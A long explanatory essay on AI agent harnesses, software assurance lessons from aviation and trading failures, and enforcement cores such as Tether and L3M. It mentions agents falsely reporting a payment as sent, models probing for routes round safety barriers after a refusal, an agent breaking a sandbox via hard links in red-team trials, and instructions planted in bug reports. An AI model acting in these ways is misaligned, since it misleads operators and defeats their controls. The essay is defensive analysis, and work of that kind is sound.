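In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described building a large harness for long jobs and then removing parts of it in response to new models. The first version used Opus 4.5 to build complete applications from a prompt of a few sentences. A planner turned the prompt into a specification, a generator built one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator clicked through the running program to look for faults.

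Rajasekaran asked this harness and a single agent to each make an editor for retro video games. In the single agent's version, the game's characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls. In the full harness's version, the game worked, with some rough edges, but it cost more than 20 times as much to make. Each ran only once, on one prompt, so the comparison shows what the extra layers can do but not how often they do it.

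Rajasekaran's general principle is that every harness component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too soon as it neared what it took to be its context limit, so an older harness cleared the context at intervals and passed a written summary to a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 mostly lacked this tendency, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets, and later dropped the sprints when Opus 4.6 arrived. Rajasekaran kept the planner because the model built less ambitious programs without it. The evaluator remained as a single check at the end, worth using only on tasks near the limit of the model's ability.

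Rajasekaran first tried to simplify the harness by cutting it back drastically, but couldn't match the original results and found it hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one component at a time worked better. If the designer of a harness can't tell which parts matter without removing them, an operator who has only read about it is very unlikely to be able to.

An operator's understanding can go out of date in the same way. Someone who learned why the old harness reset its context would know about a weakness that the current model doesn't have. A useful inventory would list each layer meant to improve performance, the weakness it makes up for, and the model it was last tested with. The list won't necessarily get shorter as models improve. Rajasekaran expects the range of useful harness designs to shift rather than shrink, because better models will make new kinds worthwhile.

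### Layers that protect

Hardly any of these tests would show the value of a permission rule. A rule that stops an agent from deleting a live database adds nothing to a benchmark score unless the agent might try to delete one during a task, and it could even lower the score by blocking a shortcut. Barbaste and colleagues find that production harnesses differ from mini-SWE-agent mainly in safety, error recovery, cost management and extensibility, not in the ability to complete tasks. Most of the code in a large harness serves these purposes or the interface, which benchmarks don't measure.

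A team should therefore test the two kinds of layer differently. It can check whether a planner helps by removing the planner and comparing the results, but to check whether a permission rule works, it has to make the agent attempt the forbidden action and see whether the rule blocks it.

Pi shows that an agent can be easy to understand but have little built-in protection. Its whole prompt fits on a page, and it runs any command with the user's full privileges, without asking. Zechner chose this design because he considers the safeguards in other coding agents "mostly security theater". He says that an agent that can write and run code can get round them, and that users who want to get work done switch them off anyway. Anyone who is uneasy can run pi in a container or limit it to tools that only read files.

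He is largely right about agents following an attacker's hidden instructions, but permission rules also stop honest mistakes. If an agent wrongly concludes that it should deploy a half-finished change, it will probably use the ordinary deployment command, and a rule that holds the command for approval will catch it. An operator who replaced Claude Code with pi to satisfy a comprehension requirement would understand more of the harness but lose that protection, unless the organisation built a boundary outside the agent.

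Some layers both raise the score and protect the operator. Wang and Huang built checks that look at the files on disk and reject the model's claim to have finished if the work is missing. Switching off five of the six checks lowered the average score by 0.152 on 18 tasks that were not used in the design. Putting the same instruction in the task text did not make up the difference. Such checks also keep false reports of success from reaching the operator. The agent that declared a payment request complete without having sent one would have failed a check of this kind.

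Written instructions can also act as safeguards, although nothing enforces them. A system prompt might tell the agent to report any obstacle that stopped its work, such as a missing file. An administrator who replaced that prompt with a shorter one could drop the instruction without noticing, and an operator might then mistake unfinished work for finished work. Anyone allowed to edit the prompt needs to know what such instructions are for, but operators don't need to know how the harness assembles the prompt.

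The payments company can use this distinction to simplify its own agent. Removing any of the 20 items that can't affect the live system would cut 12 pairs from the list of 306 to check, saving two hours. Removing the three subagent prompts would save six. To see how much the subagents help, the company could run 100 of its past tasks with and without them. If the agent normally completes about 70% of the tasks, comparing the two totals would reliably detect only a difference of 13 percentage points or more. Looking at which tasks succeeded in only one of the two setups would be more sensitive. None of this applies to the 12 critical items, which need a different test to justify keeping them.

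### What a harness does to safety scores

A harness can also change how safe a model appears. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four sets of questions about bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three harnesses. The October 2026 version reports 60,112 scored answers, while Starace, writing in June, gave the total as 62,808.

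Two of the harnesses, ReAct and a multi-agent design, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Gringras had decided in advance that differences within two points were too small to matter. The third, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives the parts to separate workers and combines their answers. When it split a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the choices, so the workers answered an open question and a final step that could see the choices used their answers to pick one.

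That detail matters because the form of a question changes the score even without a harness. When the same questions were asked with and without multiple-choice options, scores differed by about 5 to 20 points on most of the tests where Gringras compared the two forms. The two forms were also scored differently, so the differences reflect how the models were measured and don't show that the models became more or less safe.

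The averages also leave out large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. An operator who knew exactly how the harness divided questions could have predicted that scores would change, but probably not in which direction. Gringras concludes that safety tests have to use the combination of model and harness that an organisation will deploy. A model's published safety scores therefore give an assessor only weak evidence about the agent built on it.

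These questions measure what a model writes, not what an agent does when it has access to files and accounts. The agent could still delete something under a harness that leaves the scores unchanged, and a harness that lowers the scores could be safe if the agent runs in a good sandbox.

### Putting the reasoning where people can read it

Extra layers may also make an agent easier to oversee. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety, points out that reasoning done through the harness is usually in text or code that people can inspect, unlike reasoning inside the model. When two models work on a problem by sending each other messages in English, a supervisor can read the messages. A person can also reject a planner's plan before the agent acts on it, and read a rater's written objections.

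Rajasekaran's harness shows how much readable material this can create. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on what the finished work had to do and recorded it in a file. The file for one sprint listed 27 criteria, and the evaluator reported which ones the program had failed. Anyone supervising the project could have read the criteria, added to them or objected to any of them.

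The newer harness no longer produces those agreements. The model now decides how to divide and order the work, and it may write down little of its reasoning. The harness is smaller and easier to understand, but the model now makes some of the decisions that used to pass through it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) describes a general trend in which developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and recovery into the model itself. Under a comprehension requirement that covers only the harness, this change would count as progress, even if people understood less of the agent as a whole.

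Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* recommends another change with a similar effect, which is to let the model direct its own tool calls so that results can go straight from one tool to the next. The usual loop sends every tool result through the model's context, which is slow and costly when the next step needs only one column of a large table. With this change, an operator who reads the context would no longer see the intermediate results, so the trace would have to record them separately.

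Readable text helps only if it is accurate and somebody reads it. A model can write one plan and follow another, and Zechner doubts that the reasoning providers return shows what is happening inside the model. A system that uses 15 times the tokens of a chat may also produce far more text than anyone will read. The commands the agent runs are more reliable evidence than its explanations, and even the smallest harness can record them.

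If the payments company adds a planner to help the person who approves deployments, it should compare a sample of plans with the commands that followed. If they often differ, the plans give the approver false confidence, and the approval screen should show the commands.

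## What software assurance asks people to understand

Engineers in aviation, medicine and defence have long worked under rules about how much of a system's software someone must understand. Most of these rules apply to designers, and they require far more of them than of pilots or nurses.

### What designers have to account for

Aviation regulators in the US and Europe accept the DO-178C standard for aircraft software. It grades software by how much harm a failure could do. At the stricter grades, the developer has to link every requirement to the code that carries it out, and every piece of code to a requirement. The developer also measures which code the tests never run and explains each gap. Some of that code may be dead, meaning it serves no requirement and is there by mistake, and the developer has to remove it. Other code is deactivated, meaning the developer kept it on purpose, perhaps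 for another model of aircraft. Deactivated code can stay if the developer shows that nothing will switch it on by accident.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use the term "innocuity" for developers' general duty to show that any code the requirements didn't call for has no unacceptable effect. Their example is a program that needs only trigonometric functions but comes with a whole mathematics library. Developers must show that the rest of the library does no harm, but they don't have to understand it as well as the functions the program uses.

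A large harness would probably fail this test today. The prompt files in the Codex source that no code refers to would count as dead code, and an aviation assessor would want them removed. A function behind a feature flag resembles deactivated code, so the vendor would have to show that nobody can turn it on by accident.

Other standards limit complexity directly. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, calls for programmers at every safety level to keep complexity low and for architects to restrict the size of components and interfaces. It gives no maximum, so each team has to choose a limit and defend it. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, reserves the term "low complexity" for systems whose parts fail in well-defined ways and for which engineers can completely determine the behaviour under a fault. No agent that includes a large neural network would meet that definition.

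The medical software standard IEC 62304 uses the term SOUP (software of unknown provenance) for components that the device's maker did not write, or for which no adequate development records exist. The maker has to identify each component and its version and, for devices that could injure someone, state what the component must do and review the supplier's published list of known faults. The maker does not have to read the source code. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that such components are a problem even when they work well, because not knowing how unreliable they are, or in what ways, matters more than the unreliability itself.

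This is the closest match to the position of a customer using a closed harness. If the payments company treated Claude Code as SOUP, it would record the version, write down what it relies on the product to do (such as applying the permission file to subagents), and check each month's fault reports against that list. It could do this without seeing the code, but it would have to decide what it was relying on, which many customers have probably never written down.

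### A small part that somebody understands completely

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the advice of an expert panel, which assumed that one of those users would be malicious and able to run programs. The panel proposed a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program. The mechanism had to be tamperproof, impossible to bypass, and "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness could be assured.

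The panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read or write a file, the operating system did this for it with that check suspended, so the hardware didn't check every attempt. If the operating system itself was the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which the panel considered far too many to analyse completely. Codex has about four times as many lines of code as GCOS III had instructions.

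The panel also knew of teams that the authorities had assigned to attack such systems, and every team had succeeded. It noted that a failed attack would have proved little, because a less skilled team might have missed a flaw. Similarly, an agent safety case proves little if it relies on testers having failed to get around a permission rule.

The National Research Council committee extended this approach from security to any property that matters. It asked for an independence argument, which uses the way a system is built to establish that only certain components can affect the property. The argument is easiest to make when those components run on a separate processor with no shared memory. If components share memory and the programming language lets any of them write anywhere, engineers have to treat all of them as relevant, even those with unrelated jobs. The committee expected strong evidence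 at a reasonable cost to be possible only for small components. It did not expect better tools to change this, and predicted they would make simplicity more valuable.

A committee member reported a car in which the airbags would have gone off if the driver braked with the radio on while a rear window was moving. Simulation tools caught the fault in time. It required all three conditions, so an engineer who checked every pair would have missed it. The payments company has 4,960 possible sets of three and will never check them all. An independence argument avoids most of that work, because if nothing connects the radio to the airbags, engineers don't have to consider how the window might affect that combination.

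*5 Criteria for Credibility*, a set of slides that draws on the committee's work, warns that it is "dangerous if no single person understands whole case". Understanding the whole case is a much easier requirement to meet than understanding the whole stack, because one person only has to follow the full argument, including which parts of the system it relies on and why the others don't matter. The committee adds a rule of thumb that reviewing a case should take no more than a tenth of the effort of building it. If a case took 200 hours to prepare and an assessor needs more than 20 to review it, the system or the argument probably needs simplifying.

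### How understanding reduces the need for tests

Bloomfield and Rushby say that conventional assurance depends on near-complete understanding of how a system works and what could go wrong. Part of their reason is that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%.

Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing alone would take some 115,000 years to support that figure, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. But if careful design and analysis justify 95% confidence that the system has no relevant faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. A new aircraft has a small fleet in its first year, so the maker may need confidence for only 100,000 hours, which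 takes 10,000 hours of testing. Each year of safe service then supports a longer forecast.

The same reasoning applies to counts of attempts. In the invented safety case for the test-fixing agent, a permission rule held in all 50 trial deployments. An assessor who knew nothing about how the rule worked could give only even odds that it would hold for the next 50, which is one working week at ten deployments a day. An assessor with good grounds for 95% confidence in the rule could expect it to hold for about 500 more, or ten weeks.

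That confidence has to come from somebody who knows how the rule works and which routes lead to the live website. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that neural networks can benefit from this calculation, because their developers arrive at the behaviour by experiment and can't explain it. They prefer to surround such components with simpler ones that engineers understand.

### Intellectual manageability

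Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked on system safety for more than 40 years, uses the term "intellectual manageability" for the limit that all these rules are meant to enforce. A system is intellectually manageable if people can plan, understand, anticipate and guard against the ways its parts interact. She calls a system simple if those interactions have few unknowns, so the number of lines of code is only a rough guide to simplicity.

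Accidents can happen in an unmanageable system even when every part works correctly. The FAA once issued a directive about an aircraft that could warn its pilots of a stall too late if the flaps were moving, although each component met its specification. Extra protection can also add to the problem. NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that an error in one would not bring the aircraft down. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the code that managed the two versions. A company that adds a classifier, two hooks and a second approval step to its agent should therefore test how they behave together.

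Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argues that nuclear command systems avoided catastrophe partly because engineers kept unnecessarily complex software out of critical functions. This claim can't be tested by experiment, but it shows how far she would take the principle. She advises using less technology in today's nuclear systems.

NASA reached a similar view after software trouble on several space missions. *NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (Dvorak, 2009) defines complexity as "how hard something is to understand or verify", and separates the complexity a mission needs from the complexity that poor decisions add. On one mission, a scientist asked for 99% complete data, so the software team built duplicate elements and fast fault detection. When someone questioned the figure, the scientist quickly relaxed it, but the team had already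 done the work, which made the software harder to understand for no benefit. The study recommends a written reason for every requirement, and a harness developer could do the same for every layer.

Bad structure is another avoidable source of complexity. In *modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders*, Jackson (2026) proposes that each module do one recognisable job and that any coordination between modules appear in explicit rules. When a module does two jobs, he calls the fault conflation. Codex's "ultra" setting fits that description because it changes both the reasoning and the use of subagents. Splitting it into two settings would give operators one less thing to learn.

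Dvorak's study also describes how designers pass complexity on to operators. When a project is late, managers ask whether operators can work around a missing function or an unrepaired fault. If they can, the discussion often ends there. Each workaround is small, but a mission can accumulate hundreds, and operators have to remember them all. Agents already have such workarounds, such as putting lasting instructions in CLAUDE.md so that they survive compaction.

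Software contains faults that nobody understands because nobody has found them. Dvorak's study estimates that a good team with a very good process leaves about one defect per thousand lines after all testing, or 1,000 in a million lines. If each step up in severity makes a defect ten times rarer, about 900 of these would be harmless, 90 moderately serious and nine potentially fatal to the mission. At the same rate, Codex would have about 1,100 defects and the core of NanoClaw about five. The real figures are probably higher, since few harness developers work as carefully as spacecraft teams. Many of the defects in Codex, however, would be in its screens and other harmless parts. An examination can't test operators on undiscovered defects, so the study recommends containing their effects.

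### What pilots and traders did not know

Missing knowledge has contributed to some of the best-known failures of automated systems, but the people who lacked it were not always the operators.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

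The day before, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. They had not heard of MCAS either, but they used two switches to cut the power to the tail's motor, and they reached their destination. Knowing how to stop the tail's movement was enough, although they could not have explained it. After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use those switches. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew did so, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand against the force of the air. They apparently restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

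An accurate manual would probably have helped the Lion Air crew, but the Ethiopian crew had much of the missing information and still crashed. Boeing's misunderstanding was more serious. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the company had not examined how pilots would cope with the many other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, which protects even a crew that has forgotten its training.

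Knight Capital, an American trading firm, stopped using a software function called Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 programmers moved the code that notified Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody retested Power Peg afterwards. In July 2012 the firm installed new trading software that reused Power Peg's old switch, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch turned on Power Peg on that server, which began sending orders without stopping.

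According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, 212 customer orders turned into more than four million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error, but nobody treated them as alerts. The staff then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old function there too.

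Nobody at Knight seems to have known that the old function, Power Peg, could still run. If the people responding had known, they could have switched off the one faulty server. But if Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, as the rule on dead code would have required, nobody would have needed to know this. A second person checking the installation would also have caught the error without understanding Power Peg.

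Pilots can also be surprised by automation they use every day. In simulator research in the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that experienced airline pilots handled routine flights well but had gaps in their knowledge of how the autopilot's modes interact. The gaps showed up in unusual situations with little time to think. In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines pilot approaching San Francisco chose a mode that made the aircraft start to climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled back the throttles, which left the automatic throttle on but no longer controlling the speed. The pilot believed the automatic throttle would prevent the aircraft from flying too slowly. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

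A single sentence about that combination of modes might have been enough if the pilot had remembered it under pressure. Watching the airspeed would also have worked, and protected the crew from other surprises. The Safety Board criticised both the crew's monitoring and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had not explained well.

These cases support teaching operators how the system behaves, including in rare combinations, over teaching them the code. They also show that this knowledge is not enough if designers leave operators too little time or too few means to act on it.

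### The view that nobody's picture is complete

Woods drew the more radical conclusion, after a career spent studying such surprises, that the accuracy of any single agent's model of a system falls rapidly as the system becomes more complex. An "agent" here can be a person. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, the report of a workshop on failures in large internet services, opens with this claim and calls it Woods' Theorem. According to *STELLA* (2020), a summary of the report, about 20 experts from different companies brought their own incidents to the workshop and compared them in detail.

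The SNAFUcatchers say that these services keep working only because engineers constantly adjust and repair them. Without that effort, many would stop working within days and most within weeks. On this view, safety comes from people who notice that something is odd, combine what each of them knows and correct their ideas as they go. Organisations should therefore spend their time reviewing incidents, sharing what they learn, improving displays and practising recovery. An examination that certifies each operator's understanding would give false comfort, because everyone's understanding is partly wrong and will soon be out of date.

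This is a serious objection to the whole-stack version. Claude Code's caching bug supports it, because Anthropic's own engineers took more than a week to trace the bug.

However, Woods' Theorem is a generalisation from cases, not a mathematically proven result. The cases also come from companies whose engineers can usually restore a service after it fails. Restoring the service helps less when an agent has sent a customer's money to a thief. Recovery also requires a roughly correct understanding of the system, as Knight's staff discovered when they removed the wrong software.

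In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) criticizes a related school of thought, that of the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. Hollnagel contrasts "Safety-I", his name for what engineers do now to prevent accidents, with "Safety-II", which he presents as the basis for resilience. Leveson replies that his account of current practice bears almost no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

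*Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), from the same MIT research community, concedes that engineers usually can't predict every accident in a complex system, but argues that they can still prevent whole classes of accident. For example, plugs that fit only the right sockets reduce wiring errors without anyone having to predict which wire a technician would connect wrongly.

The two traditions disagree less about comprehension than they seem to. Woods is talking about a person's picture of the entire system, while Anderson and the National Research Council ask for complete understanding of a small part of it, so both views can be right about the same agent. The Council's committee also treats people as components, so if a system is safe only when operators act in a certain way, the evidence has to include an estimate of how likely they are to do so. Timed drills in which operators deal with an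 unfamiliar failure would satisfy both the committee and the resilience researchers.

### Three methods applied to a lab's own agents

The two traditions have each produced methods for analysing a system, and researchers have now tried them on AI agents. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied an AI company that lets coding agents work on its own software. They asked whether people could still limit, audit, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. The company is a composite built from public documents, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, so the findings do not describe any one laboratory.

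The first method, STECA, checks whether a plan for controlling a system is complete. It revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents describe four controls in some detail: access restrictions, lists of permitted commands, automatic tests for security-relevant changes, and sandboxes. They don't identify who writes the policy each control enforces. A sandbox can work perfectly and still give the agent too much access if somebody keeps adding exceptions, and reviewers who look at one change at a time won't notice how much access the exceptions give in total.

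The documents also leave it unclear who can pause or restrict the agents. They name someone who can expand a deployment before an audit but no one who can reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that the companies may well have such people without publishing it. An outside assessor would have to ask the companies to find out.

The second method, STPA, comes from Leveson's work. It looks for ways a control action could be unsafe even if every component works. For example, a command to stop the agent could arrive too late because the reviewers made the right decision but had to wait for approval, or because the warning sat in a queue. The public record describes monitoring with a 30-minute delay. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds would make 180 calls in that time. The person with the stop button might understand every layer of the harness and still be unable to prevent the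 harm.

The third method, FRAM, is Hollnagel's. It asks how ordinary variation in people's work could add up to an accident when nothing has failed. Carlucci and colleagues identified four patterns:

- Several safeguards weaken together because they are all under the same pressure. Staff grant more exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and review more changes in the same number of hours.
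- The company installs a new model overnight, but the monitoring still fits the old one.
- Agents write more and more of the code, tests and documentation, which later reviewers use to judge what is normal.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and then look for confirmation of the explanation.

The last pattern is that clearly explained reasoning can make a careful reviewer less independent. Reviewers could read the code before the explanation, but this would take longer, and nobody has tested whether it helps here.

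FRAM works best when analysts can watch people at work, but these researchers had only documents describing how the work should go. They also assumed the agents were not trying to defeat the controls. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios and patterns, and did not rank any by likelihood or severity. The results are therefore a list of things to check.

The list is still better than a requirement to explain each layer. A named owner of the payments company's permission file might be able to explain every rule in it while approving one harmless-looking exception a week, and after a year the file would contain 52 of them. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking the number and age of such exceptions, the time between an alert and a response, and the volume of agents' changes compared with the reviewers' capacity. These figures would show an assessor whether the owner still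 controls the policy, which an oral explanation might not.

### Where agents break the pattern

In established practice across these fields, designers completely understand a small critical part and show that the rest can't interfere with it, while operators know how the system behaves and how to intervene. This is close to a combination of the critical-parts and behavioural versions.

The accidents show that even conventional software can meet its specification and still contribute to a crash. MCAS was a small function, and its code did what its specification called for. So did the software of an Airbus A320 that landed in heavy winds at Warsaw in 1993. The designers wanted to prevent reverse thrust in the air, so the software allowed it only when both main landing gears were compressed. The aircraft slid along the wet runway for nine seconds before both gears were compressed, then overran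 the runway and hit an embankment. The National Research Council committee observes that the software met its specification flawlessly, but the specification relied on a false assumption about when an aircraft is on the ground.

Someone therefore has to understand the assumptions that connect the small part to the world. For the test-fixing agent, the assumption was that the deployment command was the only route to the live website.

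Agents add difficulties that aircraft software doesn't have. Flight software is deterministic, according to Dvorak's study, so the same state always produces the same action and pilots can learn what each mode will do. With an agent, operators can learn only the model's tendencies, and the provider may replace the model next month.

Independence is also harder to establish inside an agent, because prompts, tool descriptions, web pages and subagents' reports all enter the same context, and any of them may affect any later action. The context resembles a shared memory that every component can write to freely, and in that case the committee would treat every component as relevant. So an independence argument has to rest on something outside the context, such as a sandbox.

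After a refusal, a model may look for a way round a safety device simply because it is still working on the task, whereas aircraft parts do not. Anderson's malicious user is therefore a better guide for designers than a random hardware fault, even if the model has no harmful aim. A barrier that stops 99 routes out of 100 may work well against random faults but still fail against a model that keeps trying until it finds the open route.

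Another difference is who controls when the software changes. The committee says that a modified system is a new system, and that its developers should re-examine the evidence after every modification. Aircraft makers can plan for this because they schedule their own software changes. A customer can freeze the harness's version, but the vendor still decides when to change something on its own server.

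Finally, programmers add tools to an agent in the middle of a task, whereas pilots don't add equipment to an aircraft during a flight. The committee calls the result an accidental system and gives the example of a patient in intensive care. A dozen devices may each monitor or adjust something different, such as heart rate or breathing, connected only through the patient's body. Their designers never planned for them to work together. The committee suggests either limiting what the added parts can affect or extending the safety case to cover the whole combination. Only the first is realistic for a programmer who adds a browser tool during a task, so the limits have to be in place before the tool is connected.

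## Protecting against the parts nobody fully understands

Limits that are in place before a programmer connects a new tool must hold whatever the tool does. They let people use a tool they haven't studied, and they are one of several ways to make up for gaps in people's understanding of a harness. Each of these still depends on somebody understanding something, and a safety case that relies on one should identify what that person needs to understand.

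### An enforcement core outside the model's reach

An enforcement core is a small program that checks the agent's actions and that neither the model nor the rest of the harness can change. The Anderson report called for one in 1972. *Agent harness engineering* (Shaket, 2026) similarly argues that although agent capabilities are moving into the model, permissions, sandboxing and policy should stay in the infrastructure.

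The simplest core is a set of limits that the operating system already offers, but these have practical drawbacks. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) points out that containers and small virtual machines need extra privileges, take time to start and require someone to maintain system images, while simple limits on individual processes give weak guarantees.

Fixed limits are also blunt. Suppose an agent may read a company's inventory and may upload status reports to an outside website, but must never upload the inventory. Blocking the website would stop the reports, and allowing it would let the inventory out. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a more discriminating core, built at Google DeepMind, which handles the case like this:

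1. The agent uploads a report. Tether runs the command on a disposable copy of the files, holds the network request, and records the system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system. They show a public file going out, so Tether releases the request.
2. The agent copies the inventory over the report. Tether allows this but now labels the report as sensitive.
3. The agent repeats the first command, letter for letter. Tether drops the request.

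A permission rule that matched the command's text would have treated both uploads alike. The label also persists through any number of intermediate copies. Tether is conservative, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the new file as though it may contain the old one.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two sets of software tasks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks of the kinds it can model, but it also stopped 74 (4.7%) of the 1,590 runs that contained no attack. In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file that the task didn't require it to edit, which many companies would want to know about anyway. But if one run in 1,000 contained an attack, a 4.7% rate would mean about 47 false alarms for every real one, and whoever handled the alarms might stop reading them closely.

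The 344 do not include attacks that look normal to an operating system, such as a malicious change to code that the agent may edit. In 22% of the runs in one set and 28% in the other, spotting a problem required reading the content. The researchers also refined their policy using traces from the same benchmarks, so a company with different tasks should expect more mistakes.

Someone has to understand the policy, which has 24 rules and many exceptions. Sistla and colleagues compare the work to SELinux, a Linux security system whose practical policies took about five years to develop. Someone also has to know which parts of the core are unproven. The researchers proved properties of the policy engine, but only tested the software that translates system calls into actions such as "copy" and "upload". An agent told to break through succeeded in 40% of its early attempts, partly because the translator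 missed hard links, which are second names for the same file. After repairs, the agent failed every time, but the trial covered only ten tasks.

A programmer who uses the agent needs to know none of this beyond what a refusal means.

### Rules that start from the harm

A list of forbidden commands is a poor basis for a core's rules, because many different commands can do the same damage. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the harm instead, using STPA, a hazard analysis method from Leveson's work. In its example, a calendar agent can list events, change them and send email. A user books a private medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment when it tells the user's colleagues why, even though every tool works correctly and there is no attacker.

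The analysis lists the people the agent affects, what each of them values, and how they could lose it. The user values privacy, so one loss is an email that reveals private information. To prevent this, emails about a changed event must leave out private reasons, but that requirement is too vague for software to enforce. The researchers therefore turn it into a rule about data. Event details must be kept from people who aren't attending, anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that must be kept from its recipient. Under a separate rule about the order of tool calls, each change to an event must lead directly to one email to every attendee.

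Software can then block an action, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm it. Users see a question only when their answer matters, which should make them less likely to click through without reading it.

Doshi and colleagues checked the rules in Alloy, a tool that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules in place, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. The researchers checked a model of the system and had not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's calls.

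The rules fail if the labels are wrong. If a tool server marks a medical appointment as public, the core will let the details out. Doshi and colleagues want to require tool servers to supply labels, which is reasonable for a company's own tools but requires a lot of trust in a stranger's. Rules about the order of actions have a different weakness. A core that can only block actions can stop the agent from doing anything else before it sends the emails, but it can't make the agent send them.

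Rules can also limit what reaches the agent. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon in which an agent that sorts bug reports never reads them, because anyone could plant instructions in one. A program gives the report to a fresh subagent with no access to the project or the network and asks whether it describes a new fault in a particular component. The program then reduces the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". Three possible answers carry at most about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), so a planted instruction can change the answer but can't pass on a command. Somebody still has to consider what happens after a wrong "no" and make sure the main agent doesn't open the report itself.

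### Extensions that come with a proof

Nobody can review in advance the code that an agent will write for its own harness next week. *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (Wang and Akella, 2026) suggests checking each piece automatically as it arrives. In ext, the harness they introduced at the University of Texas at Austin on 1 December 2026, agents write policies for their own execution, and a verifier proves that each policy satisfies set rules before the policy loads. Wang and Akella let agents do this because, they argue, an agent knows more about its current task than the developer who chose a fixed threshold for compacting its context. In their example, which they ran only once per setup, Claude Opus 5.5 has a context budget of 100,000 tokens to build a social network server, and whether it finishes depends on when compaction happens.

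The idea comes from eBPF, a way to run small programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. According to *Agent-Warden* (2026), a verifier rejects any program unless it can establish certain properties, including that the program won't loop without limit and will use only valid memory. Those properties protect the kernel from a crash, but they don't ensure that the program does anything sensible. In the same way, a compaction policy could provably stay within its budget and still drop the programmer's instruction not to edit the tests, unless somebody had written a rule about instructions.

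L3M, described by Eisenach and colleagues, applies the idea to tools. If an agent keeps searching the same folders for unfinished work, it can write a program to do the search. The program's type, a description that the compiler checks, lists the kinds of access the program needs. L3M gives the program only permissions that the agent already holds, so the agent can do more without gaining new authority. An operator therefore doesn't need to read a new tool's code to learn what it could access.

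Even when a computer has checked a proof, a person has to check that the proved statement means what the safety case claims. L3M has a theorem that a file tool can't name a path outside the agent's folders, but it covers only the text of the path. A symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location, could have a path inside those folders and still lead outside them, so L3M relies on a separate check while the program runs. An assessor who read only that "confinement is proved" would miss that confinement also depends on this check.

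L3M's proofs also depend on other software working correctly, including the Lean language's kernel and compiler, six small C files, Linux and Git. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that the way the individual checks combine into a safe whole is "argued rather than proved". L3M will also enforce bad decisions. For example, it won't stop a person from giving one agent both the private source code and unrestricted network access.

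Verifiers also grow, and by version 6.11 the Linux one had more than 22,000 lines, eleven times as many as when it started. Reading it at 200 lines an hour would take about 110 hours. It can also be hard to learn why it rejected a program. In a study of 235 rejections, summarised in eBPF'26's *Schedule* (2026), 47% returned only a generic error code. Given the raw log, current language models repaired between 0% and 37% of rejected programs on the first try. An agent that can't understand a rejection may keep rewriting its extension until the verifier accepts it, so an operator should check how many attempts an accepted extension took.

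### AI reviewers

A model can read a whole harness far faster than a person can, and one model found Claude Code's caching bug once it had all the relevant code. A reliable judgement of which problems matter is harder to get.

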